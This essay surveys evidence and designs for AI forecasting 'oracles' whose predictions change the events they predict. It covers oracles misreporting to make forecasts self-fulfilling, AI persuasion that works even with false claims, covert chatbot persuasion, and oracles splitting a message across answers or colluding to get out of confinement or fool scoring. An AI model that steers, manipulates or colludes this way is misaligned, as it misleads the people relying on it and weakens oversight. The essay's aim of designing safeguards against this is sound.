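Ratings and recommendations are public, but a chatbot usually answers one person at a time. A depositor who reads in private that her bank may fail doesn't learn what other depositors have read, so she has less reason to expect a run than if the forecast were public. An oracle should therefore have less influence when a forecast works by coordinating people.

No study has compared the same AI forecast given publicly and privately. The nearest evidence again comes from Zillow. Yu, in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 home sales around Philadelphia and found that buyers and sellers seem to rely more on the Zestimate when their private information makes it harder for them to agree. An estimate that only one of them could see would be less useful for reaching agreement.

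Several things can make up for the lack of common knowledge. Many people know that others use the same chatbot and can guess that they get similar answers. If enough users act on their private answers, the market price can also convey that information to everyone. And users can publish what the AI writes for them. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, helped to predict returns. On the forum WallStreetBets, such posts tended to be emotional and came before heavier trading and greater volatility. They often followed surges in buying, so they may have reflected the excitement more than they caused it.

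A private forecast can affect an outcome without influencing a crowd if its one reader controls that outcome. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a patient will probably die. Doctors who believe the prediction may withdraw life-saving treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct.

Private answers are also harder to rebut. Critics answered Citrini's essay within days because anyone could read it, but they can't see what a chatbot tells people in a million separate conversations. Researchers can, however, regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change.

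### Persuasion, open and covert

An oracle that can argue for its forecast may be harder to resist than one that only states it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two studies, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about something else did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

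The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human performances was 9.9, which did not exceed the AI average. This is relevant to the gap between average and maximum influence because a researcher who had studied only people, even the best, would have underestimated what an AI could do.

AI's persuasive advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 55 words, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and it rose from about 12 in the limited version to 37 in the full one. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. Share prices, by contrast, reacted much less to analysts' bias than to their information,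 so a market of competing traders seems to filter out falsehood better than one person in a conversation.

The effect extended to behaviour. In a further study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. But among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

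Those participants had agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let people use it for a month, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Other users had the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

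| | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.034 only just passes the usual significance test. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result, because even among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert passages were also short, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less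 willing to keep using it.

The purpose of an oracle that steered its forecasts would be hidden, as in the covert group. But its users would have asked for the forecast and would be paying attention to it, so a lack of opportunities to persuade them wouldn't protect them. An oracle that gave only a number couldn't make the many claims that made AI so persuasive in the first experiment. Both studies measured political opinions or donations, so applying either to financial forecasts is extrapolation.

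### Trust and accuracy

Readers won't follow an oracle they don't believe. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested how readily people believe that a machine can predict them. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1, and the second held either $3 or nothing. When a random wheel determined what was in the second box, 26% of participants took it alone. When they were told that it held $3 only if an AI had predicted they would take it alone, 41% did so, even though the prediction was already fixed and taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In a larger repeat, the shares were 15% and about 43%. No AI was making any predictions, and nobody had given the participants a reason to think the supposed AI was accurate.

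People trusted human experts somewhat more than AI. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, compared with 27% when an AI had and 11% with no prediction. This suggests that estimates from human forecasters may slightly overstate the influence of an AI with no record. The experiment didn't include an AI with an excellent record, so this may not apply to one.

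The accuracy of AI forecasters therefore matters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that AI systems are beating prediction markets, but ordinary users may not get forecasts that good. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for stock market predictions, with prompts ranging from a naive question to step-by-step instructions. The systems misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next and relied on outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, they were capable of beating the market. These failures are probably less common in the newer models released since, but an investor who asks a casual question may still trust the answer too much.

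In the last experiment by Naito and Shirado, a forecaster became more accurate by influencing people. The 201 participants played the box game five times against an "AI" that made the same prediction every round. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because of the group for which it always predicted that people would take both boxes. The second box was always empty for this group, so participants who took only that box earned nothing, and many switched to taking both. The forecast fulfilled itself by setting the payoffs, much as a credit rating does when a loan contract refers to it. Participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout, so they didn't trust it more as it became more accurate, at least over five rounds.

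## What the measurements imply for oracle designs

The response slopes measured so far range from about 0.02, for unfounded changes in analysts' price targets, to about 0.5, for depositors who were unsure what others would do. An oracle gains little by steering events that hardly respond to its forecasts. *Performative Power* proves more generally that the most a forecaster can gain by steering people falls as the largest average change it could cause in their behaviour gets smaller.

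In the example of a company that may default, the probability of default after a forecast of p is 0.3 + bp. The oracle's gain from misreporting grows quickly with the slope b. The best misreport lowers its expected Brier penalty by 0.03% when b is 0.04 and by 17% when b is 0.5. At the lower slope, developers could score the oracle in the ordinary way and worry about other risks, but at the higher one they need a design that removes the incentive to misreport or limits its effects.

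### Few possible answers

A counterfactual oracle is safe because nobody reads the forecasts it is scored on. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, whose readers see every answer. This oracle must choose from a short list of allowed answers, none of which could plausibly persuade anyone to release it from confinement. To draw up the list, developers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

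Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, so five bits allow 32. A probability in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, or a little under seven bits, so an oracle that outputs only a forecast already has low bandwidth. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that short answers also limit persuasion.

The oracle's score must also cover only one answer at a time, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Several oracles could create the same problem. Suppose developers trust five-bit answers but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If one oracle supplies the first five bits and another the last five, and nobody can check the first five alone, the two could together produce a message that neither could send by itself.

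However, a short list does not reduce the slope. In the bank experiments, the forecast carried only one bit, whether "many" or "few" would withdraw, and in some groups that was enough to start a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle has given it. Take an oracle that names the share likely to do best next week and scores 1 if that share comes first and 0 if it comes last. Suppose that without a forecast, share A would gain 5%, B 4% and C nothing. If being named adds 2 percentage points, about the effect of an analyst's upgrade, whichever of A and B the oracle names will come first. The oracle scores 1 either way, so it has no reason to prefer A, which would have led without the forecast. If being named added 6 points, even C would come first if named. The question is safe only if the effect is smaller than the 1-point gap between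 A and B.

### A scoring rule for limited influence

No scoring rule guarantees honesty for every possible response. For yes-or-no questions, however, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that developers who know a limit on the slope can design a rule under which the best report is as close as they like to the resulting probability.

To see how, let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is p. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

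p − q = b × G′(p)/G″(p)

where q is the probability after publication, b is the response slope at p, G′ is the slope of G and G″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The Brier score makes the last fraction p − 1/2, which can be as large as a half. The proof instead uses an exponential rule. If G(p) = e^(kp), the fraction is 1/k everywhere, so the miss is never more than the largest slope divided by k.

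In the example about a default, with a slope of 0.5, setting k = 25 keeps the oracle's report within 2 percentage points of the actual probability. The oracle reports 64%, and the probability of default is 62%. Under the Brier score, it would report 100% and raise the probability to 80%.

The drawback is that the exponential rule penalizes errors very unevenly. The penalty for overstating a probability by a given amount is proportional to e^(kp), so it is much larger at 70% than at 30%. The table shows the difference when developers want a miss of at most 2 points.

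| Largest response slope | k needed | Cost of an error at 70%, relative to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 2.2 times |
| 0.16 | 8 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 25 | 22,000 times |

Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI trained under the rule in the last row would have almost no reason to distinguish 25% from 30%. So the rule is practical for slopes like those of analysts' price targets, but not for slopes like that of a fragile bank.

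The limit has to hold where the response is steepest, and a measured average can understate that slope. If depositors switch abruptly from waiting to withdrawing their money, the slope has no finite maximum and the guarantee doesn't apply.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error that developers can guarantee falls no faster than the slope. This matters little when the slope is low. For three outcomes, the Brier score already keeps the combined error (the square root of the summed squared gaps) below 0.82 times the slope, or about 0.03 for a slope of 0.04. At a slope of 0.5, the limit is 0.41, which is nearly useless.

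Audits are another way to shrink the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds a penalty for reports that differ from the event's original probability. If that probability is 30% and the slope is 0.16, an oracle scored by the Brier rule gets its best expected score by reporting 25.3%. Adding an expected audit penalty equal to the squared difference raises the best report to 28.1%. But the auditor needs an independent way to know that the original probability was 30%, and the paper says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

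### Forecasts for each possible action

Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking for conditional forecasts, which give the outcome for each action that the reader might take. Boeken and colleagues use the example of officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, then no single forecast is correct, because a high one leads officials to prevent the wave and a low one lets it happen. A conditional forecast that the wave will come without distancing but not with it is correct whatever the officials decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes conditional forecasts when it gives future temperatures for several levels of pollution.

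This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the action. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the number for "no distancing" again influences the outcome it predicts. The condition is plausible for a ministry choosing between two policies, but rarely for a share price, which depends on the separate decisions of thousands of traders. In such cases, a program can request a prediction of the outcome under each number that might be published, as the outer program in the Scientist AI design does.

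The second difficulty is that developers can score only the forecast for the action the reader takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which certain intensive care patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If an oracle reports both numbers honestly, the hospital provides the care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the oracle claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and nobody tests the false claim. The expected penalty then falls to 0.09, because a 90% risk is closer to certainty than a 20% risk.

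Boeken and colleagues discuss three remedies:

- The hospital can reward the oracle for good outcomes, with 1 point for a survival and 0 for a death. Honesty then earns 0.8 on average and the lie earns 0.1. A small bonus for accuracy keeps the reported number correct. But this gives the oracle a stake in events, and somebody has to put a value on every outcome.
- If many similar patients receive the same treatment, the hospital can estimate the noise and subtract it. If a share d of n patients die after a forecast of f, the penalty is (d − f)² − d(1 − d)/(n − 1). On average this equals the squared miss alone, so the oracle gains nothing by steering the hospital towards predictable deaths. A one-off event such as an election gives too few outcomes for this.
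- The hospital can sometimes choose the treatment at random and give more weight to the results of rare choices. If it gave each option to at least 5% of patients, it would multiply the rarest scores by 20. It would also have to deny some patients care that it expected to save them.

### Joint scoring

Hudson's own solution makes predictors compete, and it needs neither random treatment nor a value for each outcome. It has three steps:

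1. Two or more predictors each forecast the outcome of every available action.
2. For each action, the user keeps the most favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best.
3. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, all for the action taken.

The scores add up to zero, so one predictor can gain only what the others lose. With two predictors, A and B, and the Brier score, A's penalty minus B's is

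(a − q)² + q(1 − q) − [(b − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (a − q)² − (b − q)²

where a and b are now their forecasts and q is the true probability. The noise term, q(1 − q), cancels. A more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by bringing it about.

Suppose A tells the hospital that the risk with extra care is 95%, while B honestly reports 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast, 20%, and provides the care. A's forecast is off by 75 percentage points, so A loses 0.56 and B gains the same amount. If both predictors claimed 95%, the hospital would withhold care and both would score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the user takes the action they would have chosen with full knowledge. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this zero-sum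 form can achieve that, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

A user could search 1,000 actions in ten rounds by repeatedly splitting the actions into two groups and keeping the better group.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user usually chose the action that looked best. The training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing that choice. Without joint scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the user took. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, joint scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked fastest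 when the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the model.

The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a toy environment, and the proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Real predictors make honest mistakes, and a user who keeps the most favourable forecast for each action will tend to pick the most overoptimistic one. Averaging the forecasts would reduce this problem, but the proof for averaging extends beyond two predictors only if they can cooperate. The predictors also have little incentive to be honest about actions the user rejects. And if two predictors agreed to lie together, both would score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Hudson's training discourages this by holding the rival's forecast fixed while each model learns.

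### Limits on publication

Developers can also reduce an oracle's influence by controlling who sees its forecasts and when. Boeken and colleagues mention a team of Covid forecasters who predicted only the near future, before new health measures could change the numbers. This works when people respond slowly. But share prices respond within minutes and recover slowly, as United Airlines' did after the false story about the company, so a short horizon increases an oracle's influence on them.

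Restricting who sees a forecast helps most when readers would otherwise copy one another. A regulator who learns that a bank is weak can inspect it or lend to it, while depositors can only withdraw their money. The restriction fails if the forecast leaks or if depositors notice the regulator's sudden interest.

Refusal is the safest response to a question with several fixed points, and a program could check for these before it answers. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, publishing a forecast of 5% makes the chance of a run 8.5%, and forecasts of 30%, 70% and 95% make it 24.6%, 71.8% and 92.8%. The resulting chance is above the forecast at 5%, below it at 30%, above it at 70% and below it at 95%, so there must be at least three fixed points between these forecasts. Several are possible because the chance of a run rises by up to about 1.2 points for each point added to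 the forecast. If it always rose by less than 1 point, there could be only one fixed point.

The check is only as reliable as the program's model of how depositors respond. A refusal can also alarm people if the oracle normally answers. Developers could avoid that by announcing in advance that the oracle never gives the public a forecast of any bank's survival, so that people can't infer anything about a particular bank from a refusal.

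Using several models reduces the incentive to steer, because each model controls only part of the published number. Suppose the default example has a slope of 0.5, readers see the average of several forecasts, and each model separately minimises its own Brier penalty.

| Number of models | Published average | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 65% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% |

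With ten models, the average is close to the fixed point of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same in a model of prediction markets, where prices end up near a fixed point if each trader has little weight. But the average still influences the company, whose chance of default would be only 30% after a forecast of 0%. The benefit also depends on the models acting separately. If all ten coordinated, they would do best by reporting 100%, as a single oracle would. Models with similar training might coordinate without communicating.

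### Measuring influence by withholding answers

Developers could measure an oracle's influence in use by withholding some of its forecasts at random and comparing what happens with and without publication. The erasures of a counterfactual oracle already provide such a comparison. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a related test that assigns one of two predictions to each case at random. If the event then happens with probability u in one group and v in the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

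N = 3.84 × [2(u + v) − (u + v)²] / [2(u − v)²]

The number of cases needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 190 cases per group, and detecting one between 50% and 51% takes about 19,200. With these sample sizes, the test detects the difference only about half the time, because the expected result just reaches the threshold for significance. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases.

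The next table applies the formula to forecasts that differ by 10 percentage points from what readers expected, for events with a probability of about 50%.

| Response slope | Change in probability | Cases per group for a 50% chance of detection | For an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 770 | 1,600 |
| 0.16 | 1.6 points | 7,500 | 15,300 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 points | 120,000 | 245,000 |

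If developers withheld only 1% of forecasts, even the middle row would take about 770,000 forecasts in total. Large platforms can run trials of that size when each user makes a separate choice. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix altered its recommendations for five weeks in groups of about a million users each. But all the readers of a forecast about one bank share a single outcome, so a million of them still count as one case.

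Prices are easier to study than yes-or-no events because they show small changes directly. If a share's two-day return has noise of 2.1% and the slope is 0.04, publishing a forecast of a 10% rise adds 0.4% to the return. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 440 published and 440 withheld forecasts. Developers can sometimes also observe how people respond to a forecast. Rodemann and colleagues suggest that a route-planning company count how many drivers in a sample change their route because of its predictions.

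Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on data from a Japanese fashion website that randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of a page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data showed a tiny effect for men's clothing and none for women's. The test detected the men's effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000, so a test that finds no effect may have used too small a sample.

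The test also compares averages, so it would miss forecasts that made half the companies safer and the other half riskier by the same amount. Results for five-year defaults would take five years to arrive. Withholding a forecast also measures the effects of information and influence together. To isolate influence, developers could round forecasts up or down at random, so that a forecast of 62.5% sometimes appears as 60% and sometimes as 65%. The evidence behind the forecast would be the same in both cases, but with a slope of 0.16 the test would need about 61,000 cases per group. Random rounding would be hard to justify for medical forecasts, where a small change could affect someone's treatment.

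### Matching the design to the question

No single oracle design suits every question. The slope for the share comes from studies of analysts' price targets, while the slopes for the bank and the policy are judgements based on the experiments and models.

| Question | Likely response slope | Main hazard | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 0, because rain doesn't respond to forecasts | Ordinary error | Public forecasts with any strictly proper scoring rule |
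| What will one company's share cost on a given date? | About 0.02 to 0.4 | A false forecast comes true because the date arrives before the price recovers | A bare number averaged over separately trained models, a date months away where possible, and random withholding to check the slope |
| Will this bank survive the year? | Near 0 for a strong bank, and above 1 near the point where depositors run | The forecast starts a run | No public answers about any bank, and conditional forecasts for the regulator |
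| Which of these policies will work best? | Near 0 for the result of each policy, but large for the choice between them | False forecasts about the policies that the government rejects | Conditional forecasts with joint scoring |
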